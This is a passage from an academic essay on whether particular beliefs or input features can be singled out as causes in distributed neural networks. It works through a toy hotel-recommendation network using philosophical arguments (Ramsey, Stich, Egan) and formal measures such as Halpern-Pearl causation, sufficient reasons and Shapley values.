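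If a discovery could tell us whether one stored proposition played a part, as this concession allows, then the question already makes sense, and we may simply not know the answer. In the terms of the first section, the argument shows that a casual look at the weights leaves the answer underdetermined. To show that the answer is indeterminate, one would also need to show that there is no hidden code. Researchers can now investigate this by experiment, using systematic methods of searching for discrete variables in distributed codes.

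A second proposal was to identify beliefs with patterns of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. We can treat these values as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, and other sentences give other points. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for a given sentence only while that sentence is its input.

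The reply is a good objection to treating patterns as stored beliefs, but Egan points out that stored beliefs and beliefs in use may need different accounts. Older models also have difficulty with stored beliefs, since they cannot hold a separate symbol for everything a person believes. The Clouseau question is about which belief was in use, so a pattern that exists only briefly might be the right thing to look for. We would have to find a pattern for the train belief or the hotel belief in the activity that led Clouseau to his conclusion.

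Network A is a poor test case because it doesn't reason from one sentence to another. Its answer to "Cats have legs" is the closest it comes to an inference, and that answer might come from "Dogs have legs", from "Cats have paws", or from both. Retraining the network without "Dogs have legs" and checking whether the answer changed would measure the effect of that training example, but would not show that a stored belief was active when the network gave its answer.

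The third proposal avoids the problem of duration by identifying a belief with a lasting disposition. Network A is disposed to produce a certain pattern for "Dogs have fur" even when it is processing something else, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such dispositions cannot act separately, because a network has them all at once and the same weights underlie them all. They see no way to say that the disposition concerning the train had an effect on this occasion while the disposition concerning the hotel had none.

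### Whether shared weights can act separately

That last answer depends on a principle that Forster and Saidel (1994) tried to refute in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. As they understand the argument, it assumes that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They presented a concrete network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

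Ramsey replied that no feature of their network was both truly distributed and truly causally discrete. He was more willing to make concessions on the separate argument about kinds.

Network B shows why his distinction matters. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, while the code for every other property starts with two zeros. Two input units are therefore on for "Fish have eggs" and off for all the other training sentences. If those units connect to all four hidden units, their eight weights have no effect on the network's response to "Dogs have fur", because they multiply zero. Someone could also reset those weights so that "Fish have eggs" gave the hidden units the same values as the false sentence "Fish have legs". The network would then classify "Fish have eggs" as false, while its outputs for the original 16 sentences stayed the same, so it would have lost one item of information, much as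 Henry did.

Ramsey's reply would apply here too. The eight weights can act separately only because no other training sentence uses them, which is an accident of how "eggs" is encoded. The other weights that help produce the answer are shared with other sentences.

But two items can share weights and still have separate effects. In the altered hotel network from the first section, a good price sets hidden units A and B to 1 and 1, and a pool sets them to 1 and −1. The weights from A and B to the output are 2 and 1. Together these weights store two items, that a good price counts for 3 and that a pool counts for 1. We can split each weight into a part for each item by requiring the price item to contribute 3 for a good price and 0 for a pool, and the pool item to contribute 0 for a good price and 1 for a pool. Only one split meets these requirements.

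| | Weight from A | Weight from B | Contribution if the hotel has only a good price | Contribution if it has only a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| price item | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| pool item | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| actual weights | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both weights store both items, so neither item has its own connection to the output. Yet when the hotel has only a good price, the pool item's two parts contribute 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out. In a clear sense, the price item is active and the pool item is not, so the principle that Forster and Saidel attacked is false in general.

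Once we knew which patterns stood for a price and a pool, there was only one way to split the numbers 2 and 1. Someone on Ramsey's side could still object that the network contains only those two numbers and that we split them ourselves. A better objection is that this example is unusually simple, because the contributions just add up and there are as many units as items. In Network A, the hidden units apply a nonlinear function to their sums, and four units have to handle 16 sentences, so nothing guarantees such a clean separation. Whether a larger network allows one depends on how it stores its information, and knowing that the storage is distributed isn't enough to settle that.

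### Whether folk psychology has a view about inner structure

Egan mainly objects to the step from "no discrete parts" to "no causal role for particular beliefs". This follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to cause anything, and she says that Ramsey and colleagues never argue for that. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a discrete cause of the disease. The gene's complicated chemical structure probably has no special significance in biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene does nothing.

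In her view, beliefs in folk psychology are inner states with meanings and effects, and folk psychology includes no claim about how they are built. Children can explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and wants by the age of six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have any view of how these states work inside the head. Adults largely agree about who believes what, even if some think beliefs are states of the brain and others think they belong to a soul.

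Egan doesn't reduce beliefs to behaviour. A robot that Martian scientists steered by remote control might behave just like a person, but its own beliefs would not be causing its movements. Folk psychology would be false if most "people" were such robots. She thinks only something this fantastic would clearly falsify it, and that discovering a distributed network in the head would not.

Bogdan reaches a similar conclusion in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. If folk psychology assumes only that some mechanism underlies beliefs, a distributed network could be that mechanism. Connectionism could refute the stronger assumption that the mechanism consists of discrete, meaningful parts, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that folk psychology makes it.

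Bogdan looks for the evidence in what people say about each other. Someone can truly say that David believes the sand is hot, whether David is an English speaker, a small child or a chimpanzee, so the sentence can hardly describe how David stores the information. Introspection doesn't help either, since Bogdan's own spontaneous thoughts seem to him a loose run of associations, which if anything would favour connectionism. He suggests that folk psychology succeeds precisely because it ignores the underlying mechanisms.

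Martin Davies took the opposite view in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991). As Egan reports his argument, someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, uses a single capacity both times, a grasp of the concept *bachelor*. Davies thinks this requires one inner state at work in both inferences. Distributed networks typically have no such state. In an example from the connectionist Paul Smolensky, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar contain related but different subpatterns for coffee. Egan answers that people may well assume a single capacity, but that the idea of a single inner state comes from a rival scientific theory, on which the mind works like a conventional computer.

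The Clouseau example doesn't depend on people having an opinion about how the brain stores beliefs, and Egan and Bogdan make a good case that most people have none. People think Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel. If that is true, something has to make it true, however the brain stores the two beliefs. The comparison with genes is less helpful because a geneticist can compare people who have the sickle-cell gene with people who don't, whereas Clouseau has both beliefs and we want to know which one he used. Egan suggests that the current activation pattern might explain which beliefs are in use. This is the right kind of answer, but she doesn't work it out.

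Bogdan's more radical reply is that when people assign causal roles to beliefs, they may not be trying to trace actual causal paths in the mind. That may be true when someone merely predicts that David will stay off the hot sand, but it is harder to accept for April, the job candidate in the previous section, who wants to know whether her race led to her rejection.

### Clark's test and Stich's answer

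The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that there must be a fact about whether a particular belief caused an action, but denied that this requires a discrete part for each belief. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, he argued that a good high-level description can group together physically different mechanisms, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if it doesn't pick out discrete inner states.

In a 1991 exchange with Stich, Clark proposed a way to decide which beliefs were causes. We first establish that the subject is a genuine believer, who must at least understand the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life. We then apply the but-for test to each belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They wouldn't have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. So the first belief was a cause and the second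 was not, however thoroughly the brain mixes the two together.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answered with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train came to mind first and led him to conclude that the butler was lying, while his belief about the hotel did nothing. Without the train belief, the hotel belief might well have come to mind instead and led him to the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the train belief would then not be a cause, although by supposition it was. The inference was overdetermined, as the hotel network's recommendation was.

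Stich is right that this simple test cannot capture everything people mean when they say that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. But it would fail just as badly for a semantic network, where a researcher could see that the search reached the train node and never reached the hotel node. So the failure is no evidence that distributed networks are special. Stich also starts by assuming that the train belief was the cause, but the dispute is about whether that could be true in a distributed network. Clark could reply that in such a network the counterfactuals are all there is to know. He would then have to accept that in cases like Clouseau's there may be no fact about which belief was the cause, and so give up part of the everyday view he wanted to keep.

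By then Stich had come to doubt the final step of the 1990 argument. If folk psychology is badly mistaken, whether beliefs exist depends on whether the word "belief" still refers to anything. On one theory, the word refers to whatever fits most of what people say about beliefs, so if nothing fits, there are no beliefs. On another, it refers to whatever lies at the start of the chain of uses that led to ours, so beliefs could turn out to be very different from what anyone imagined. The 1990 paper had suggested that the correct theory lay somewhere between these two. Stich now thought that there was probably no correct answer in such cases, because people have no clear intuitions about what a word refers to when the theory behind it is badly wrong. If so, "there are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false.

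This affects what we should call the states of a distributed network, but not what those states do. In the altered hotel network, the pool item contributes nothing when there is no pool, whether or not we call it a belief.

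## When several sets of factors were each enough

In Stich's example, only Clouseau's belief about the train came to mind, and he drew his conclusion from it alone. The but-for test would give the same result even if both beliefs had come to mind together and he had drawn his conclusion from both.

When several events could each have produced an outcome, Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) calls it *preemption* if only one of them did, and overdetermination if the events are on a par. This sense is narrower than the one in which the hotel's recommendation was overdetermined, so we call the narrower kind *symmetric* overdetermination.

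In the usual example of preemption, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. By the but-for test, then, her throw was not a cause, which is clearly wrong. For symmetric overdetermination, Schaffer imagines two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it. Again neither throw passes the but-for test, but here the right answer is less obvious.

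A one-sided vote has the same feature with more people. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern compare a candidate who wins 11–0 with one who wins 6–5. Each of the six supporters made the difference in the close vote, but nobody did in the one-sided vote. Any six of the eleven supporters would have been enough, which gives 462 possible sets of six.

The hotel network is more like this vote than like the two rocks. None of the hotel's features is a but-for cause, but unlike either rock, none was enough by itself. Any two sets of features that were each enough must overlap, because two separate sets would need a total of at least 10 to each reach the threshold of 5, and the hotel has only 8. Schaffer discusses a similar example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a single blow from a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, though a somewhat lighter blow would have been enough.

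### Testing for a cause under changed circumstances

One way to repair the but-for test is to apply it to a situation slightly different from the actual one. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Suzy's throw. But if Suzy had not thrown, it would have depended on Billy's, so it is difficult to say which changes are allowed.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an answer in 2001 and revised it in 2005 in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a situation with variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. Here φ is the outcome, ¬φ is its absence, and X ← x is an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x. In the original definition, X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if three conditions hold.

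1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
2. For some set W of other variables and some values w, the outcome depends on X once W has those values:
   - [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some other value x′ of X;
   - [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, where Z′ is any selection of the remaining variables and z their actual values.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. X can be several variables at once, and this condition removes the ones that do no work.

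The first line of condition 2 is the but-for test under changed circumstances. The second line stops the change from interfering with what actually happened, and rules out Billy. To apply it, we need variables for whether each rock hit the bottle as well as for whether each child threw. Let W be Suzy's throw, and suppose she doesn't throw. The bottle now depends on Billy's throw, so the first line holds. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, as the second line allows, the bottle stays whole even though he throws, so the second line fails. Suzy's throw passes the corresponding test. Rival definitions agree about her, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) finds that none of those it compares has trouble with the case.

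The 2005 revision made the second line stricter. Suppose that A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with a different gun. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun was a cause of the prisoner's death. Under the revision it isn't, but the result in the hotel case is the same.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed condition 2 more thoroughly. In the modified version, we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so w must be the actual value of W. The second line then holds automatically and can be dropped. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and imagine that she didn't throw, the bottle survives. No choice of variables to hold fixed would make whether the bottle breaks depend on Billy's throw.

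The two versions disagree about symmetric overdetermination. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match each start a fire big enough to burn down a forest. Under the original definition both are causes, since either would have made the difference without the other. The modified definition does not let us suppose that the other was absent, so neither is a cause alone. The two together are one joint cause, because both would have to be absent for the forest to survive. Halpern calls each *part of a cause* and suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

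### Five causes or seven

In the hotel example, the variables are the five features and the recommendation. Under the original definition, each feature is a cause of the recommendation, and we can show this for each one by removing just one other feature.

| Feature tested | Feature also removed | Total with the tested feature | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| price | distance | 6 | 3 |
| distance | price | 5 | 3 |
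| reviews | price | 5 | 4 |
| breakfast | price | 5 | 4 |
| pool | price | 5 | 4 |

In each row, the network recommends the hotel with the tested feature and rejects the hotel without it. The second line of condition 2 also holds, because putting back a feature that the hotel actually had can only raise the total.

Under the modified definition, none of the features is a cause by itself. The other features have to stay as they were, and removing one feature never brings the total below 5. A joint cause is a smallest set of features whose removal does, which means that their weights must add up to at least 4. Price has a weight of 3, so it needs one partner, and any of the other four will do. Distance has a weight of 2, so without price it needs two of the three smallest features, which gives three more sets. The three smallest features by themselves add up to only 3. The hotel therefore has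 seven joint causes:

- price with distance, price with reviews, price with breakfast, and price with the pool;
- distance with reviews and breakfast, distance with reviews and the pool, and distance with breakfast and the pool.

Every feature is part of at least one joint cause, so under both versions every feature, not just price, had some part in the outcome.

The original definition can count too many things as causes. Halpern reports an example from Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Only A's supporters count as causes of A's victory. But if a third candidate, C, is on the ballot and gets no votes, B's two supporters become causes too. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, the result would have been 9–2–8. If one of B's supporters had also voted for C, A and C would have tied, so A's victory in that imagined election depends on that supporter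 voting for B. The modified definition doesn't count B's supporters as causes, because nobody actually switched to C.

On the other hand, the original definition is closer to a test that many lawyers favour, legal scholar Richard Wright's *NESS test*, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) shows that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet. The hotel's pool passes the NESS test because price, reviews and pool are together enough for a recommendation, but price and reviews alone are not.

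Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful. If so, "was the pool a cause?" has a definite answer under each definition, and which definition we choose depends on what we want to use the word for. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes an extension that gives a degree of responsibility instead of a yes or no. Assigning degrees of responsibility is one of several ways to divide the credit.

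Outputs of trained networks also commonly have several causes. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) wrote a program that finds every minimal cause of a network's output under the modified definition. They tested it on small networks with up to about 30 yes-or-no inputs, and 68.7 per cent of the cases had more than one minimal cause.

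Their inputs also depended on each other, unlike the hotel's. In a model of loan applicants, high expenses can cause a negative cash flow, so an explanation that changes only the cash flow leaves out the expenses behind it. In a case study on a US food assistance programme, treating the features as independent more than doubled the median number of causes per decision, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious according to their model of how the features were related. The hotel's count of seven therefore also depends on how we assume its features are related. If hotels with a pool always served breakfast, we could not remove the breakfast and keep the pool.

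### Susan, Greg and the word "because"

A separate line of work in computer science identifies the factors that guaranteed an outcome, whereas Halpern and Pearl look for those that made the difference. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) illustrates this approach with a classifier that decides college admissions. It admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and also have applied before, have a high grade average, or have work experience.

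A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a minimal set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the others are. Susan passed the exam and has a high grade average, but she is a first-time applicant with no work experience. The decision about her has one sufficient reason, which is that she passed the exam and has high grades. Greg has lower grades, but he passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. The decision about him has two sufficient reasons: passing the exam together with his earlier application, and passing the exam together with his work experience.

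A characteristic is *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason. Changing it alone changes the decision, so it is also a but-for cause. Greg's exam result is necessary, but his work experience is not. If a decision has only one sufficient reason, Darwiche and Hirth call it the *necessary reason*. Susan's decision has a necessary reason, but Greg's doesn't because it has more than one sufficient reason.

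The *complete reason* is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". For Greg, it is that he passed the exam and either had applied before or had work experience. Darwiche and Hirth allow the statement "the decision was made because of these characteristics" only when those characteristics are the complete reason, which requires that there be only one sufficient reason. So the college admitted Susan because she passed the exam and had a high grade average, but no such statement is true of Greg.

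This definition is stricter than ordinary English. Most people would accept that Greg got in because he passed the exam, since he would not have got in otherwise. Darwiche and Hirth themselves write informally that he was admitted because he passed the exam and met one of two further requirements. But their definition does rule out telling Greg only that he got in because of his work experience, which would be easy to say in ordinary speech.

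The hotel has five sufficient reasons, and the weights in each add up to exactly 5:

- price and distance;
- price, reviews and breakfast;
- price, reviews and pool;
- price, breakfast and pool;
- distance, reviews, breakfast and pool.

No feature appears in all five sufficient reasons. Price comes closest, but the hotel's other four features are enough without it. So the hotel has no necessary features, and under this definition the network did not recommend it "because" of anything. "Because the price was good" could not be true of any hotel that this network recommends, since price alone never reaches the threshold. If a hotel has only a good price and a short distance to the centre, its single sufficient reason is that pair of features.

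Other networks do allow a one-word answer. In the cheese festival example from the first section, with the threshold at 5, good weather is enough by itself and the other two factors together are not. So even on a day when all three factors were favourable, the unit's output was "go" because the weather was good. With the threshold at 3, the other two factors together are also enough, so that statement is no longer true.

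Darwiche and Hirth also define statements of the form "even if ..., because ...". For example, the network would have recommended the hotel even if the price had been poor, because the hotel is central and has good reviews, breakfast and a pool. Price is the only feature for which we can make such a statement, because removing any other single feature leaves at least two sufficient reasons.

To prevent the recommendation, we have to break all five sufficient reasons, so each of the seven joint causes must share at least one feature with every sufficient reason. Price and reviews together do this, because price appears in the first four and reviews in the last. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, express the same relation in logic. We can write a complete reason either as a list of alternatives, each of which is enough, or as a list of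 conditions that must all be met. The hotel's conditions are "price or distance", "price or reviews" and so on, one for each joint cause. Darwiche and Ji call these conditions "necessary reasons", although the 2020 paper used that term for a single sufficient reason.

### A unique answer, and what it costs

The complete reason is unique up to logical equivalence, meaning that any two correct ways of writing it are true of exactly the same inputs. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, presents it as the answer to the question "What is the reason for a decision on an instance?" If he is right, that question has one determinate answer for every decision of every classifier of this kind. The full answer here includes all five sufficient reasons, so someone who names only the price has given part of it.

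The answer is unique only once we decide what values the other features might have had. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason for neural networks. The strictest must guarantee the output for all values of the other features within some range, as the college example requires. A weaker kind must preserve the output only when the other features have fixed "baseline" values, and another must preserve it only with high probability.

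These can give very different answers for the hotel. Suppose the baseline is a typical hotel that has breakfast and a pool but lacks the other three features. Adding a good price brings the total to 5, so price alone is a sufficient reason. Now suppose instead that each of the other four features is present in half of all hotels, independently. A hotel with a good price then has a 75 per cent chance of a recommendation, so price alone is sufficient if we require 75 per cent but not if we require 90. Each of these questions has a definite answer, and someone who insists that price was the reason may have one of the weaker ones in mind.

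Complete reasons can also be very long. The complete reason for her win in the 11–0 vote includes 462 sufficient reasons. For large networks, even finding a smallest sufficient reason is computationally hard, as Bassan and colleagues prove for all three kinds. But a long disjunction may have a short equivalent. "At least six of the eleven voted for her" covers all 462 possibilities, so length alone isn't a decisive objection.

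But sometimes the short equivalent is the whole rule the network follows. Darwiche notices a version of this problem. The weakest condition that guarantees a "yes" is a description of all the cases that get a "yes", which would be a trivial explanation because it is the same for every one of them. He avoids this by requiring that the reason mention only characteristics the instance has. That works for Greg, whose complete reason leaves out high grades, but not for our hotel, which has every feature the network gives weight to. The hotel's complete reason is equivalent to "the weights of its features add up to at least 5", which is the network's whole rule. The traveller who asked why the assistant chose this hotel would learn how the assistant chooses hotels in general.

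### Whether a disjunction can be a reason

One might doubt that a disjunction, even an informative one, can cause an outcome or be a reason for it. Greg's earlier application and his work experience are facts about his life, but "one or the other" seems to be only a way of talking about them.

In 2005, Halpern and Pearl ruled out disjunctive causes. They argued that once all the facts are known, "A or B was a cause" can only mean that A was a cause or that B was, though they said they had no strong intuition about how best to treat disjunctions. Their argument fits their definition, under which two factors that were each enough for the outcome are each a cause. It fits Halpern's modified definition less well, because there neither factor is a cause by itself, even though the outcome depended on at least one of them being present.

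Sartorio (2006), in *Disjunctive causes*, defends the idea of disjunctive causes with the example of a train heading for a broken stretch of track. One person switches the train to another track, and someone else repairs the broken one. The tracks meet again further on, and the train gets through. Either act alone would have been enough to get the train through. She argues that when both happen, each deprives the other of its effect, so neither is a cause. In her view, the cause is that one or the other happened. Günther (2017), in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, finds her argument convincing and extends the Halpern-Pearl definition to handle such causes.

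Schaffer thinks that in symmetric overdetermination each factor is a cause by itself. Anyone who knew that one vandal's rock was on its way could have predicted the broken window. An unbroken chain of events leads from each throw to the glass, and a court would hold each vandal responsible. Those who say that only the two throws together were a cause have to explain where the pair gets its power if neither throw has any. Schaffer also borrows an example from the philosopher Louis Loeb. Someone works out that the dog must be outside and, at the same moment, sees it through the window. He still inferred that it was outside, although he would have believed it anyway. By the same reasoning, a Clouseau who thinks of both beliefs at once has inferred his conclusion from both.

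These arguments apply to the sufficient reasons, each of which would have been enough, but not to single features of the hotel, since nobody could predict a recommendation from a pool alone. On Schaffer's view, then, the recommendation has five overlapping causes. He explains talk of "the" cause as a matter of emphasis, since people pick out the cause that is unusual or under someone's control, or that they just want to talk about. So there would be a fact about which sets were causes, but no further fact about which one was *the* cause.

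Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, objects that this makes two rocks that were each enough to break the window look too much like two rocks that were both needed. Schaffer would call each throw a cause in both cases, but stopping one rock would save the window only if both were needed. Swanson proposes that when each rock was enough, it is indeterminate whether the first throw caused the break, and likewise for the second, but determinately true that the break was due to one throw or the other. *What caused what?* (2017), which proposes a way to measure causes in networks of simple units, reaches a similar result for cases like the hotel's. When several sets of conditions were each enough, it treats it as undetermined which of the smallest sets was the actual cause.

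Swanson is right that we need to distinguish the case where both rocks were needed from the case where each was enough, but we don't need indeterminacy to do it. Under Halpern's modified definition, each rock is a cause in the first case and only part of a cause in the second. Schaffer could also say that both throws were causes and add, as a separate fact, that stopping one would not have helped. Everyone in this dispute agrees about what would have happened if either rock had missed. Swanson leaves open whether the indeterminacy is in the world or in the word "cause", which might stand for any of several precise relations. If it is in the word, his position is close to the view that the traveller's question is ambiguous, except that he thinks our use of the word doesn't favour any one meaning over the others.

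Whether a disjunction can be the *reason* for a choice, meaning the consideration on which it was made, depends on how the choice was made. An admissions officer might check only that Greg meets at least one of the further conditions, without caring which. That officer went by "he has applied before or has work experience." Another officer might look for work experience first, find it, and stop reading. That officer went by the work experience alone. Both officers admit the same applicants, so Greg's complete reason is the same for both.

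### Two networks with the same outputs

Darwiche and Hirth translate a classifier into a logical formula that makes the same decisions, then work only with the formula. This lets them apply the method to many kinds of classifier. It also limits the whole approach, because two networks that give the same output for every input must have the same sufficient reasons and the same complete reason, however differently they work inside.

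We can build such a pair from the hotel example. In the *price-first* network, a hidden unit called the shortcut switches on when a hotel has both a good price and a short distance to the centre. A second hidden unit, the backup, adds up all five features with the usual weights, plus the shortcut with a weight of −4, and switches on if the total reaches 5. The network recommends the hotel if either unit is on. Our hotel switches on the shortcut, so the backup's total is 8 − 4 = 4 and it stays off. When the shortcut is off, the backup follows the original rule, so this network recommends the same hotels as the original one.

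The *price-last* network differs only in its shortcut, which switches on when a hotel has a short distance, good reviews, breakfast and a pool. This shortcut also switches on for our hotel, and the backup again stays off. This network also recommends exactly the same hotels.

If we include the hidden units among the variables, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives opposite answers about the price in the two networks. In the price-first network, we keep the backup off, as it actually was, and remove the good price. The shortcut then switches off and the recommendation disappears, so the price is a cause by itself. Distance is too, but the other three features are not part of any cause. In the price-last network, distance, reviews, breakfast and the pool are each a cause by themselves, and the price is not part of any cause. Both are cases of preemption, with the backup corresponding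 to Billy. Such backup routes also complicate experiments on language models, because removing one part can activate another.

Here the network's file shows which factors produced the recommendation, while its outputs do not. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that we need evidence about the actual process to distinguish preemption from symmetric overdetermination. With a network, we can get this evidence by checking which hidden units were on. If the assistant were the price-first network, its statement that the price was good would name one of the two features that produced the recommendation. If it were the price-last network, the same statement would be a false explanation of the recommendation.

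Adding variables is not always so helpful. Halpern shows that we can change what counts as a cause of the forest fire just by choosing which variables to include. If we add a variable for "the match burned the forest without any lightning", the lightning becomes the only cause, although nothing about the fire has changed. He regards this as a strength, because the variables in a model reflect what we want to know. It is a problem for anyone looking for the one real cause.

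Hidden units are real parts of a network, but relying on them can also mislead us. In the altered hotel network from the first section, hidden unit A is price plus pool, B is price minus pool, and the total includes 2 × A + B. If we remove the pool and the short distance, the total is still 5 and the network still recommends the hotel. But the modified definition lets us hold B at its actual value of 0 while we remove them. A then falls to 1, the total is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the network no longer recommends the hotel. Distance and pool therefore become a joint cause that was not among the original seven. Yet no real hotel could produce A = 1 and B = 0, because that would require half a good price and half a pool.

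In the original hotel network, all five features feed directly into the output unit, which adds them up, and there is no shortcut or backup. If we include the total as another variable, the seven joint causes stay the same, and nothing inside the network corresponds to one of the five sufficient reasons more than to the others.

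## Dividing the credit among weak factors

Even if nothing in the hotel network singles out one of the five sufficient reasons, some features may have contributed more than others. Price has three times the weight of the pool, so it seems to deserve more of the credit. On this view, the traveller's request for *the* reason has no determinate answer, but there is a determinate ranking of reasons, or even a determinate percentage for each. "Mainly because of the price" could then be true even though price was neither necessary nor sufficient for the choice.

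Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate such numbers. Two of the best known give very different results for our hotel.

### How close each feature came to deciding

Chockler and Halpern build on the definition of an actual cause, which asks whether a factor would have made the difference under changed circumstances. They count the changes. If k is the fewest other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one, the factor's *degree of responsibility* is

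1/(k + 1).

A factor that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. In a 6–5 vote, each of the winner's supporters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before any one supporter became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each has a responsibility of 1/501.

None of the hotel's features is decisive as things stand, but we saw in the previous section that removing one other feature can make any of them decisive. So k is 1 and responsibility is 1/2 for each of the five features.

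A degree of responsibility measures how close a factor came to being decisive, not its share of a total, so the five numbers can add up to 2.5. By this measure price and pool are equal. But the measure doesn't count the ways each factor could have become decisive. Removing any one of the other four features would make price decisive, whereas the only single removal that would make the pool decisive is removing price. Someone who feels that price mattered more may have this difference in mind.

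### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value* does divide the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, and economists use it to split shared costs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the procedure. We add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes as each one arrives, and average each feature's changes over all possible orders. As a formula, feature i receives

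the sum, over every set S of other features, of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

Five features can be added in 120 orders. If the output is 1 for a recommendation and 0 otherwise, exactly one feature in each order changes it from 0 to 1, by bringing the total to 5. Price is always that feature when it is added third or fourth, and never when it is added first or last. When price is added second, it changes the output only if distance was added first.

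| Feature | Orders in which it tips the decision | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| price | 54 | 0.45 |
| distance | 24 | 0.20 |
| reviews | 14 | 0.117 |
| breakfast | 14 | 0.117 |
| pool | 14 | 0.117 |

So if the features were added one at a time in random order, price would have a 45 per cent chance of tipping the decision. But the output unit adds all five in one step, so the 0.45 describes the network's rule, not an event that took place when it chose this hotel.

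The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it is the only method with four attractive properties. The shares add up to the whole output, a feature the model never uses gets nothing, features that play the same role get the same share, and if we add two models together, we can add their shares. This uniqueness might suggest that a network has one correct division of credit.

But rival measures have uniqueness proofs too. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares a feature's importance to a voter's power. On this comparison, the hotel network is a committee whose members have 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and need 5 to pass a motion. Political scientists and mathematicians have devised many indices of power for such committees. The Holler-Packel index counts the sufficient reasons that include a feature, and the Deegan-Packel index divides the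 credit for each sufficient reason equally among its features. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) proves that each index is the only measure that satisfies a particular list of properties, with a different list for each.

For the hotel, the Holler-Packel index gives price a score of 4, reviews, breakfast and pool 3 each, and distance 2. The Deegan-Packel index gives the same order. Distance came second by the Shapley value, but both of these indices rank it last, below the pool, which has half its weight.

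The shares also depend on which output we divide. The hotel's total of 8 splits into 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so price receives 37.5 per cent of the total but 45 per cent of the decision. Both divisions rank the factors in the same order here, but the order can also change. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared a model's probability, the logarithm of its odds and its yes-or-no decision, and found that even the most important feature could differ between them.

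### Bricks, mortar and multiplication

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin raised a more basic objection to dividing credit. He argued that when causes interact, it makes no sense to assign each an amount of the single result they produced. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of the two materials is a senseless way to decide who did more. Lewontin was objecting to claims about how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment.

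Some causes make separate contributions. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober begins with a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Classical physics has one law for the gravitational force and another for the electrical force, so we can calculate each from the details of this one case, compare their contributions, and then combine them. When factors interact, there may be no separate amounts to compare.

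Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs, 3 and 4, and outputs 12. To calculate Shapley values, we start from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of each factor. If the baseline is (0, 0), putting in either the 3 or the 4 alone leaves the output at 0. Whichever we put in second gets credit for all 12, so averaged over the two orders, each gets 6.

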